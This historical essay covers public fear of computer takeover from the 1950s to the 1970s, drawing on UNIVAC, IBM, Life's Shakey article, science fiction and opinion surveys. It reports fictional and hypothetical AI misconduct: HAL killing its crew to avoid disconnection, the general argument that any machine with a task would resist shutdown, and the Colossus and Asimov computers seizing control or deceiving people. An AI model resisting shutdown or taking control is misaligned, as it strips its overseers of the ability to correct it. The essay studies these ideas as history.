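At 8:30 p.m., with about 5 per cent of the votes in, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Eisenhower, with 438 electoral votes. The polls had pointed to a close race, and the programmers thought the machine must be wrong. They did more calculations and toned down the numbers, and the landslide forecast did not go on the air until about 10:30. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes. One of the engineers later admitted that some of them had trusted the Gallup poll more than their own computer.

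People often tell this story as a victory of machine over man, but it is also a fairly clear case of people failing to defer to a machine. Experts overruled a printed answer, despite the authority that Johnson and Kobler thought such answers carry, because it conflicted with what they already believed. This was reasonable, since the machine had never done the job before. The risk was that forecasters who remembered 1952 might hesitate to overrule a surprising printout that was wrong.

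UNIVAC was also less remarkable than it seemed. Broadcasters had been forecasting elections from early returns long before they had computers, and UNIVAC did much the same calculation faster. Human commentators still supplied most of the analysis that night. Jack Gould, reviewing the coverage for the New York Times, thought UNIVAC had been "more of a nuisance than a help". The networks still saw the appeal of a contest, and in 1956 ABC set the pollster Lou Harris against a computer under the title "Man vs. Machine".

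Mickelson put UNIVAC on the air because he expected people to want to see it, and he gave the machine a personality to make it less frightening. The CBS broadcasts therefore do not fit very well with the idea, suggested by words like "Frankenstein" and "monster", that the computer frightened people because it was half human and half machine. If that mixture had disturbed the audience, giving UNIVAC a personality would have made it more frightening. The idea may still be part of the explanation for the computer villains of later films.

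### A machine that does only what it is told

Computer makers had helped create the awe that they later had to calm. Harvard's Mark I was unveiled in 1944 in a stainless-steel case with blinking lights because Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, had insisted on a futuristic look. In 1961 the president of Remington Rand told a computer conference that people said one top American physicist with a big enough computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. The claim suited a military audience, but it might have made engineers worry about their own jobs.

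Most of the fear the industry faced was about jobs. In the summer of 2000 Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes some of them. In one cartoon a boss shouts at an employee, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the company has an electronic brain for that. The joke is that the employer now prefers the machine to Morris, and nothing in it suggests that the machine wants control. The industry responded with a public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress, where a subcommittee spent nine days on automation in October 1955.

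A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed large computers offered some reassurance, finding that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected had lost their jobs. Yood adds that some companies had moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant, so the low number of dismissals does not show that the jobs survived.

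Yood thinks the image of the giant brain may have been the main reason computers took so long to live up to their promise. The effect of that image is hard to separate from the other reasons he gives. The machines of the early 1950s could do little beyond simple tasks such as payroll, and older executives were reluctant to hand over their data to young computer managers. A company that had expected great savings and got only a faster payroll would have been slow to order a second machine, even if no cartoon had ever made computers look frightening.

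The best-known answer to the image of the computer as a giant brain was that a computer does only what people tell it to do. Lovelace had said something like this about the Analytical Engine, and Samuel used a version of it against Wiener. The slogan suited salesmen because it implied that a manager who bought a computer would still be in charge, and that nobody needed to feel inferior to a machine they described as an obedient idiot. It was also convenient when a computer produced an absurd bill, because the blame could be put on whoever wrote the program.

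The slogan was an effective answer to anyone who thought the machine had a will of its own, but it did not address Wiener's worry about machines that carry out the wrong instructions exactly. It also did not address the situation in the Evening Bulletin cartoon, where ENIAC was not going to disobey the officials, but they had stopped trying to solve the problem themselves.

IBM sometimes explained computers to the public as well as offering reassurance. In January 1967 the New York Times gave two pages to how a computer works, covering binary numbers, magnetic memory and the translation of a program into machine language. Greenspun (2021), in *The New York Times explains computers circa 1967*, points out that Louis Robinson of IBM helped the newspaper's science writer with the article. Readers who worked through those pages would have understood what "only what it is told" meant much better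 than people who had only heard the slogan.

### Did fear drive IBM out of AI?

In the 1950s IBM employed several pioneers of AI. Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped organise the Dartmouth project, managed Samuel's work on checkers, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems. By the early 1960s IBM had lost much of its interest in AI. A popular explanation is that the research frightened customers and shareholders.

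The story owes a good deal to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, but her account is more complicated. According to the passage in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, IBM had justified the chess work as a way of showing businessmen that computers could handle problems as hard as their own. At a stockholders' meeting, Thomas J. Watson Jr. had to explain why the company was wasting money on games. In this account, the stockholders thought the work was frivolous rather than frightening.

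The people who worried about fear were the sales executives. They thought that the machines might prove "so psychologically threatening" that customers would refuse to buy them, and so they ran a hard-sell campaign presenting the computer as a "quick moron". McCorduck connects the popularity of Lovelace's dictum with this campaign. But the passage contains no customer who actually refused a computer out of fear, only executives who thought that one might. Sales were growing quickly in any case. That does not prove that the executives were wrong, since their campaign may have worked. (The NCCU article itself isn't reliable on every point. It has Samuel leaving to join a competitor in Europe, whereas he retired from IBM in 1966 and went to Stanford.)

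The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that IBM's interest in AI "cooled" and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field. The book does not give the report's reasons, and it says that work on checkers and chess continued. IBM therefore decided against a large programme but did not abandon the subject. The internal report would be the best evidence of IBM's reasons. Without it, explanations have to rest on recollections and on what made business sense.

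Samuel's recollections support an explanation based on cost. Samuel (1983) remembered in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer who spent company time on checkers, even against a machine. He therefore did much of the work in his spare time, and he added the learning feature partly to make it respectable. He finally got time on the computers because his program could run indefinitely, which made it useful for testing new machines. The test crews let him use the factory floor from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and one night he had four large computers learning checkers. IBM's disapproval went back to the early 1950s, before his program was well known enough to frighten anyone.

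A company also had little to gain from AI in 1960. Customers were buying computers for payrolls, and programs that played chess or proved geometry theorems didn't help with that. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency funded AI at a few universities so heavily that private spending looked unnecessary. Project MAC at MIT spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. This money came too late to explain IBM's report, but it helps explain why IBM had no pressing reason to change its mind.

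Cost and the lack of a product are therefore more likely reasons for the decision about research, while public fear of computers, or companies' worry about that fear, better explains the advertising. The two were connected, because a salesman who called the computer a moron would not want a colleague telling reporters that it would soon beat the chess champion. Such a prediction could embarrass the sales department, but that is much less serious than a panic among shareholders.

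Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, thought that public and professional attitudes were holding AI back. In a 1960 paper, "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", he reviewed the common objections to machine intelligence and tried to refute some of them. He wanted people who were sure that machines could never think to tolerate research on the question, though he did not expect to convert them. He suggested treating intelligence as a continuum, so that people could ask how far along it a machine had come instead of arguing over whether it was intelligent.

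Armer worried most about disbelief. If disbelief was the main obstacle, the industry's slogan that a computer is a quick moron made it worse, because people who had learned it had no reason to support research into making computers intelligent. The slogan could also leave them unprepared if the research succeeded.

### Life magazine meets Shakey

In 1946 scientists had corrected reporters who used frightening words, but by the 1960s some researchers were using such words themselves. In 1964 Robert Emrich told an audience at Columbia University's engineering school that his work in computing was like guiding a plough drawn by a tiger. He was pleased with the progress as long as the tiger moved forward, but wondered what would happen when it turned round and looked at him.

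The most famous example is *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), published in Life on 20 November 1970. It described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where a team had built a robot on wheels, which the institute called Shakey, with an "e". In the heading above the article, Life promised "the fascinating and fearsome reality" of a machine with a mind of its own, but it left out "fascinating" on the contents page of the same issue (Life, 1970).

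A scientist typed an instruction for Shakey to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled along the corridor, looked into one room after another and found the platform in the fourth. Its wheels could not climb that high, so it pushed a ramp against the platform, detected that only one corner was touching, straightened the ramp, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach had just been thinking that the wheels were too small, and he got gooseflesh when he realised that "Shaky" was "thinking the same thing".

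This was impressive planning for 1970, although a block, a ramp and a platform are much easier to deal with than an ordinary room. Darrach also told Life's readers that Shakey understood only about 100 written words and that computers could hardly tell speech from noise. But he thought it could travel about the moon for months without instructions, and he called its control program an "ego". The institute's original proposal of 1965 had offered its sponsors a more practical long-range goal. *Shakey*, a page on the website Cyberneticzoo, quotes that goal as developing machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment".

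The article is remembered mainly for what Marvin Minsky is supposed to have said in it. Darrach quoted him as predicting that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky was also quoted as warning that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

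McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record in their histories of AI that Minsky believed Darrach had misquoted him. No recording has settled the matter, but Minsky's other statements make some parts of the quotation more believable than others. The Harvard Crimson (1968) quoted him as saying two years earlier that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He then wondered whether people could keep any control over them. He had therefore expressed the worry about control well before he met Darrach.

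The date is more doubtful. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which is much longer than eight years. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes that forecast and then quotes him as adding that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". That would support the shorter forecast, but its wording differs from Life's and its date is three years earlier, which suggests that the remark changed as people repeated it.

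Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought it too optimistic, and a common answer was "give us 15 years", but he reported that all of them agreed such a machine would come. That meant 1985, the year by which Herbert Simon had predicted machines capable of any work that a man can do. Even if Minsky never said "three to eight", the more cautious forecasts in the article were also badly wrong.

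The rest of the article presented most of the arguments about takeover to a mass audience. Darrach described computers that design better computers, a spiral that Minsky feared "could get out of control". He expected officials to hand over the economy and military strategy because machines would be quicker and cheaper. A computer might also, without any malice, write a program that overrode its own ethical instructions. When he asked why people could not simply unplug it, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be like cutting off the country's food supply. It would also leave the country at the mercy of the Russians, who were only about three years behind. This argument applies even if the machine does not resist being switched off.

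Darrach mentioned that many computer scientists considered all talk of autonomous computers to be "cybernetic hoopla". He explained that most of them were engineers preoccupied with hardware, so a reader could easily conclude that they did not understand the subject. Samuel, one of the firmest doubters, had made his career in vacuum tubes, but he had also written a checkers program, and Darrach listed a checkers program among the forerunners of Shakey's ability to reason.

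## Novels and films about computers that take control

By the time Life introduced its readers to Shakey in November 1970, filmgoers had seen one computer murder the crew of a spaceship and another seize control of nuclear missiles. Unlike headline writers, who could merely hint at a threat, novelists had to explain what made a useful machine dangerous and what goal it then pursued, and their explanations differed widely.

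### Workers who rebel

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots are made of artificial living matter and are not computers or machines. A factory produces them and sells them as cheap workers and soldiers. They rebel after a woman who pities them persuades one of the factory's scientists to alter some of them to feel more as people do. Their leader wants no master and intends to rule others. According to Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, the play became the prototype for later stories about inventors who lose control of their creations.

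In a passage quoted in Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal traces stories of this kind to much older accounts of "intelligent people being used as tools" and argues that they are not about technology at all. Her reading fits *R.U.R.* well, but it also makes the play a poor guide to machines. People resent being enslaved without anyone designing them to, whereas a machine would resent its work only if its makers had given it something like resentment, on purpose or by mistake. Čapek noticed this difference and included a scientist in the play to explain the robots' resentment.

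Other writers treated consciousness as enough to make a machine seek control. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) summarises Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which a scientist gives a metal brain consciousness by passing "T-waves" through it. When he goes away, the brain starts building 300-foot giants to take over the world.

### Networks that wake up

In other stories, the machine becomes conscious because it has grown so large, without anyone designing it to. An article at Aberystwyth University mentions Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which people wire all their computers together, ask whether there is a god, and are told that now there is.

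In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, satellites link the world's telephone exchanges, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at once. A group of engineers work out that the network now has more switches than a brain has cells, and that the ringing was its equivalent of a newborn's cry. They expect it to behave like a baby, looking for food, in this case electricity, and playing with whatever it can reach. By the end of the story it is too late to disconnect the network.

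In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities keep attaching new hardware to Mike, the computer that runs the Moon's services. He becomes self-aware when he has about one and a half times as many switching elements as a brain has nerve cells. Mike is lonely and wants to understand jokes better. He helps the Moon's colonists win their independence from Earth, largely because his few human friends ask him to. He also poses as a human leader he has invented, and the colonists follow him without knowing he is a computer.

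Clarke and Heinlein reduced the idea behind Turing's atomic pile analogy to the number of parts in a machine. Telephone exchanges were designed only to connect calls, so Clarke had to assume that the arrangement of the parts hardly matters. The theorems about perceptrons are evidence against that assumption.

The number of parts in a machine is also no guide to its motives, so each writer had to find a personality for it elsewhere. Brown chose a god, Clarke a baby and Heinlein a lonely practical joker. Even if a big enough network would become conscious, its size is no reason to expect it to be hostile.

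### Machines that carry out their orders

Isaac Asimov thought it silly for fictional robots to turn on their makers just because Frankenstein's monster had. He called the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, as people put handles on knives and banisters on stairs. From the early 1940s, his own robots followed laws that forbade them to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and required them to obey orders that did not conflict with that rule.

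The argument works against the metal giants, but a safeguard protects only against dangers that its maker foresaw. In much of Asimov's fiction, robots follow the laws and still cause trouble. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

Asimov also described a takeover by machines that obey his laws of robotics. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers manage the world economy so well that people follow all their advice. Losing the computers would harm people, so the computers quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence. The story's expert on robot psychology concludes that humanity has lost any say in its own future and approves of the change.

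Jack Williamson had found the same idea horrifying. Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* places his "With Folded Hands" (1947) among stories about people who depend too much on machines or are displaced by them. Its robots, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The robots work without fault and pursue only the goal their inventor gave them, like the machine in Wiener's bottle factory.

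In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the 1970 film, the American government gives a computer control of the country's missiles, with orders to prevent a nuclear war, and seals it off so that nobody can interfere with it. The computer discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a connection to it. The two governments agree, but they become alarmed at how much the machines are exchanging and cut the link. The computers fire missiles until the governments restore the link.

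The combined machine then announces that it will abolish war, govern the world and kill anyone who gets in the way. It is still doing its job of preventing war, since the people most likely to start one control governments and armies. Its builders made the takeover possible by deliberately giving it no off switch.

HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When it learns by reading their lips that they may disconnect it, it kills four of the five crew and tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him endanger it. Kubrick left the original error largely unexplained. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, officials have ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake, which conflicts with its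 basic design to report information truthfully.

A machine with any task has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. HAL therefore had a reason to resist even without loving life, but Clarke also gave it a fear of death. He explained that HAL had never slept and so did not know that it could wake up again.

I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, two of the researchers who had worried about intelligent machines, advised Kubrick on the film. Clarke used their names in the novel, where they discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks grow themselves. He wrote that nobody would ever know in detail how a brain made this way worked. The names are firm evidence that Clarke knew of their research. There is much less certainty about what the two men told Kubrick about how HAL should behave, because the evidence is mainly later recollections. Advising on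 the film also did not mean that either man endorsed its plot.

People who built computers also found fiction in their own trade press. Six of the stories in Ascher's bibliography appeared between 1957 and 1960 in *Computers and Automation*, the magazine that later printed her article.

### Computers in charge of weapons

In *WarGames* (1983), a schoolboy dials into the Pentagon's defence computer, thinking it belongs to a computer company, and starts a game of "global thermonuclear war". As KQED puts it, nobody has told the machine that they are just playing, and it tries to win. The decisive mistake comes before the boy appears. In the opening scenes, more than a fifth of the officers in a drill fail to launch their missiles, so the Air Force takes people out of the silos and connects the missiles to the computer.

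*WarGames* ends happily because the computer learns. It plays noughts and crosses against itself until it finds that neither side can force a win, then simulates every nuclear war it can generate and gives up. It avoids the disaster that Wiener expected from war games only because its scoring counts a war that destroys both countries as having no winner.

*The Terminator* (1984), the most famous film about a machine takeover, explains the machine's motive much less fully. A soldier from the future says in a few sentences that a defence network became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that the network's operators had panicked and tried to switch it off, which gives it much the same motive as HAL.

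*WarGames* influenced the US government. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his senior military adviser whether someone could break into the country's military computers. The answer was alarming, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. His question was about intruders, though, not about a computer acting on its own.

### What larger samples show

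Most of these titles are famous because they are dramatic, so they may not be typical. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics at Ithaca College, surveyed a wider range of fiction in 1962 and concluded that the conscious machine that turns on its makers "no longer seems to be a major theme". Her bibliography includes 28 stories and novels, 25 of them published after the war. She listed only one of the 25, Robert Sherman's "Problem for Emmy" (1952), under her heading about machines dominating people. It fits the heading only loosely, since it is about a computer that begins to type "Who am I?" over and over.

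Ascher found many more stories about people who stop creating or deciding things for themselves. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961), authors destroy the machines that write all fiction, then discover that they can't write any themselves. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer picks the president by testing the candidates, and a few men who understand how it works fool it into choosing their candidate.

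She thought a 1961 story in the *Saturday Evening Post* had probably reached the most readers. In it, a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax office refunded to her by mistake. She finally gets to see the "boss", a computer, because no human brain can grasp the system any longer. The story depicts Burck's third fear three years before he described it.

Ascher left out most robot stories, and fictional robots were more likely to rebel than computers. But she quotes the editor Groff Conklin, who thought Asimov's laws had greatly strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel.

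Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) covers 225 works, mostly short stories, from 1930 to 1977. She recorded 33 characteristics of each, such as the date, setting and fictional computer's purpose, and used a computer to look for patterns. She then sorted the fictional worlds into three kinds. An isolated world contains a character or two and a single problem. A closed world is a rigid society, usually a dystopia. An open world keeps changing, and people and machines can live in it peacefully. She preferred the open kind and complained that many writers relied on stock conventions instead of learning the science.

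The entry *Warrick, Patricia S* in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the study impressively thorough, though it concentrates on Asimov. The study's statistics are less useful than its size suggests. Warrick names only a few of the 33 characteristics, so nobody can repeat the analysis. Labelling a plot as a conflict between man and machine also doesn't show who started the conflict or which side the writer was on.

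In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
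| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

A list of fears alone would miss their connection to hopes. People hope that a machine will give them power over their enemies, but a machine strong enough to do that is also strong enough to turn on them, as in *Colossus*. The paired categories describe what people have imagined, but they cannot show how many believed it.

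*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa et al., 2022) sorts 115 fictional AIs into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The killer robot is therefore only one kind of fictional AI. Many computers in 1960s films were harmless. The essay *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* finds that computers in film and television of the 1960s and 1970s mostly appeared in plots about gambling, greed, seduction and crime. In *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), Steve McQueen plays a naval officer who uses a ship's missile computer to beat a casino at roulette.

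### Did films make people afraid?

KQED credits HAL with making an impression on the public where scientists had not. But the fear of computers predates HAL, although films are commonly said to have caused it. Wiener and Samuel had their argument in 1960. In August 1961 the *Ithaca Journal* reassured readers who had "uneasy feelings" about a machine takeover that "one can always pull out the plug". Burck described the fear of superior machines in 1964, four years before HAL appeared. Ascher quotes the *Ithaca Journal* editorial and suggests that the fear still disturbed the public after science-fiction writers had moved on. Older works such as *R.U.R.* may have helped to create this early fear, but *2001* and later films can only have spread or strengthened it.

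Researchers could get good evidence that a film causes fear by randomly assigning people to watch it or a different film, and measuring their fear before, just after and some months later. They could also follow people for years to see whether those who watch such films become more fearful than those who don't.

*Great Expectations?*, a paper on what people expect of social robots, notes that worries about losing control of robots, or being replaced by them, match typical science-fiction scenarios. This resemblance does not show that films caused the fears, because screenwriters and viewers may both have got the idea from the news.

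Pintér's Hungarian review, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), covers English-language research up to 2025 on the social effects of science fiction's portrayals of AI and robots. He found few experiments and no long-term studies. The earliest study of the public that he covers dates from 2008, so none of this research examined the first audiences of *2001* or *The Terminator*.

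In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee questioned 1,541 Americans and found that people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, even after allowing for differences such as age. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 about weapons that choose their own targets. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose these weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*. Neither survey shows whether the viewing or the distrust came first, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous.

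A later survey suggests that science fiction films do not frighten everyone who watches them. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting or opposing AI, as Pintér reports. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often talked about technology supported it less.

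The closest experiments do not show whether fiction makes people expect a machine takeover. James Bingaman and his colleagues changed people's support for AI by showing them short texts and pictures, some of them from films, but not whole films. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini showed films to 128 engineering students, nearly half of whom then thought a technological takeover realistic. Nobody had asked the students beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, used a much better design, with a full-length robot film, a control film and two rounds of measurement. However, they studied whether science fiction gives meaning to disconcerting technologies, not whether it makes people expect a takeover. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes another experiment that measured opinions before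 and after. Some of its participants read about large-scale dangers from AI, but in articles rather than fiction.

In the most informative recent work, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, usually to describe the bad future. Most found the bad future easier to describe than the good one, for which they had few stories to draw on.

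Yet most of the students did not expect the bad future to arrive, at least not in that form. They typically thought that the films exaggerated a real problem, or that anything so extreme was one or two hundred years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they thought the films were so unfair. This suggests that films influence how people describe a machine takeover much more than whether they believe it will happen. The sample was small, young and educated, and the students were assessing themselves.

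The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger gives a reason to distrust the claim about films. Pintér reports that she studied earlier disputes over other technologies and argued that experts use science fiction as an "alibi". If experts can say the public is only repeating a film, they don't have to answer the public's objections. Wiener based his 1960 objections on a checkers program, so blaming films would not have answered them.

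But comparisons between viewers and non-viewers may also underestimate fiction's influence. One of the Budapest students said he had never seen *The Terminator* but that it had influenced him anyway. People like him pick up the story from jokes, pictures and conversation, and a survey that measures only how often they watch science fiction would count them as unexposed.

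## How many people were afraid: surveys and counts of news articles

In the 1960s, pollsters began surveying the public about their fears of computers. Most of the questions were about jobs, privacy and being treated as a number, and few asked whether machines might take control. A high level of worry in these polls therefore does not necessarily indicate fear of a takeover.

### Useful tool and thinking machine

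Robert S. Lee published the best-known early study, a national survey of American adults, in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. Later writers usually date the interviews to 1963. Lee asked people whether they agreed with statements about "electronic brain machines", and concluded that two beliefs lay behind their answers. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool for science and business. The other was that it is an "awesome thinking machine" that can think as people do and is rather strange and frightening. People who held one belief were no more or less likely to hold the other.

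Lee used factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying attitudes can account for the answers to many questions. If people who agree with statement A usually agree with B and C as well, a single attitude may be producing all three answers. If answers to D are uncorrelated with answers to A, D probably reflects something else. The researcher calculates a small number of "factors" that reproduce these correlations, and a loading for each statement on each factor, which measures how closely the two go together. The researcher then names each factor for what the statements with the highest loadings have in common. "Awesome thinking machine" is therefore Lee's description and may not be how anyone he interviewed would have put it.

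A study for the Canadian government, the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), prints its loadings and so makes a good worked example. The statement that people were going too far in using computers had a loading of 0.63 on one factor. The statement that computers would take over people's personal lives had a loading of 0.56 on the same factor. If nothing else connects the two statements, the correlation between them should be about

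0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35

which is moderate. The statement that computers are important in scientific research also had a loading of 0.56, but on a different factor. Its correlation with the other two should be close to zero, as long as the factors are independent and the smaller loadings are negligible.

When two beliefs are independent, some people hold both, so the beliefs do not divide people into two camps. Suppose that 60 people in every 100 think the computer is a useful tool and 30 think it is a thinking machine. If the beliefs are independent, 30 per cent of the 60 believe in the thinking machine, as do 30 per cent of the other 40, so 18 people hold both beliefs. The two beliefs are consistent because whether a thing is useful and whether it has a mind are separate questions, just as plenty of people are sure that an operation will help them and are also frightened of it.

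In the Canadian survey, 86 per cent agreed that computers were important in scientific research and 71 per cent agreed that they would cause unemployment, so at least 57 per cent must have agreed with both. A poll cannot show how any one person reconciled the two opinions. Finding that out takes long interviews, like the ones Sherry Turkle later held with computer users.

### Canada in 1971

The Canadian interviewers questioned 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. Only 13 per cent said they had any direct contact with a computer, but 72 per cent received something at home that a computer had printed, most often a bill.

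| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71% | 24% |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% |
| Computers will make people think less | 55% | 38% |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | 38% |
| Computers threaten our personal privacy | 37% | 48% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
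| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

Many more people worried about jobs and about being treated as numbers than about computers taking over. Still, more than a quarter of Canadians agreed that computers would take over their personal lives, which seems to show that many people feared machine rule.

Someone who agreed with the statement about personal lives might have imagined a machine giving orders, or only an endless supply of computerised forms and bills. The factor analysis suggests that the second meaning was more common. The statement belonged to the same factor as the ones about unemployment, people becoming numbers, thinking less and the threat to family life, so it looks like part of a general complaint about what computers were doing to society. The statement that computers can think like humans belonged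 to another factor, along with the opinions that computers make some decisions better than people and would help government and business to decide well. Canadians who believed in a thinking machine therefore tended to admire it, and were not especially likely to be afraid. Lee had found awe and fright together in one factor, so the two studies disagree on this point.

The percentages alone also set a limit. A fear of being ruled by humanlike machines requires a person to believe both that computers can think as people do and that they will take over. At most 14 per cent of the sample can have believed both, and if the two beliefs were independent, only about 4 per cent did. (A person could fear a takeover by machines that think in some other way, or by machines that do not think at all, but nobody asked about that.)

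The centre warned that the seven factors gave only a rough picture. Together they accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in answers to the 27 questions. The statement "think the way humans can" had a weak loading of 0.27, so the factor explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in answers to it. The public had opinions about computers, but many people had not thought about them enough to have consistent opinions.

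To learn who was most afraid, the centre divided the sample repeatedly, each time by whichever question best separated the fearful from the calm. It scored everyone's fear of depersonalisation and loss of control on a scale with an average of zero. The first and most important division was over whether personal information was likely to leak from computers. People who thought leaks likely averaged +0.23, and those who thought them unlikely averaged −0.28. People in the most frightened group were also outside the mainstream of employment and expected computers to change children's lives greatly. Yet the group most enthusiastic about the technical benefits of computers was also outside the mainstream of employment, which fits Lee's finding that the hopeful and fearful beliefs don't exclude each other.

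In late 1970, before the main survey, the centre held small group discussions in Toronto and Montreal about a possible computer terminal for the home, and these produced much more dramatic material. People in Montreal called the computer "la savante" and "machine idéale", and the researchers compared their attitude to the deference that many of them had traditionally shown the Pope. The fears the researchers listed included man being taken over by "robots". Some women saw the machine almost as a rival that would be able to communicate with their husbands and better-educated children but not with them.

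The survey found somewhat less fear of computers in French Canada than elsewhere, although a historian who had only the discussion groups would probably conclude that French Canadians were exceptionally frightened. The groups had about ten members each, so they were useful for discovering what people might say, but the survey was needed to measure how common those views were.

Most people also expected the trouble to come later and to affect others. Asked how much computers would change their own lives, 45 per cent said not at all and 39 per cent said somewhat, but half expected the lives of children at the time to change a great deal or entirely. The fear therefore looks less urgent than people's agreement with some of the statements suggests.

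### American and Australian surveys

In 1971, the same year as the Canadian fieldwork, *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) sponsored a national survey in the United States. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), an article in the engineering magazine *Computer*, probably describes this survey, and its title gives the main result. According to figures a later pollster quoted for comparison, 54 per cent of respondents agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 per cent disagreed. Three quarters thought credit-rating data banks were a worthwhile use of computers.

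The political scientists Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay asked about other technologies as well as computers. For *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973), pollsters interviewed 980 adults in California in the summer of 1972. They asked whether each of five technologies had made life better or worse, and by how much. Sixty-four per cent said that automated factories had made life better, and 19 per cent said worse. When La Porte and Metlay combined the answers on all five technologies, 40 per cent of strong liberals thought that life had become worse, compared with 14 per cent of strong conservatives.

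They added computers to the list in the spring of 1974, when they reinterviewed 472 of the same people and questioned a new sample of 316. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) lets readers compare the results for the new technologies with those for older ones.

| Technology, 1974 | Made life worse | In between | Made life better |
|---|---|---|---|
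| Household appliances | 8.5% | 5.0% | 86.5% |
| Computers | 14.5% | 12.1% | 73.3% |
| Automobiles | 16.4% | 12.0% | 71.6% |
| Atomic bomb | 55.8% | 21.7%* | 25.6%* |

(*The three printed figures for the bomb add up to slightly more than 100, so at least one must be wrong.)

Californians thought about as well of the computer as of the car, although their answers on the bomb show that they were quite willing to condemn a technology that frightened them. When La Porte and Metlay asked whether more technology would help with various social problems, more people expected harm (42 per cent) than help (32 per cent) only on the privacy of personal records. On jobs, 49 per cent expected help and 24 per cent expected harm, a much more optimistic result than in Canada.

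Both surveys also asked about twelve technologies that might become widespread in the future, none of which was a thinking machine. The item about computers described storing "large masses of information" about the public for administrators to use in making decisions. Respondents had no opportunity to say whether they expected computers to replace the administrators.

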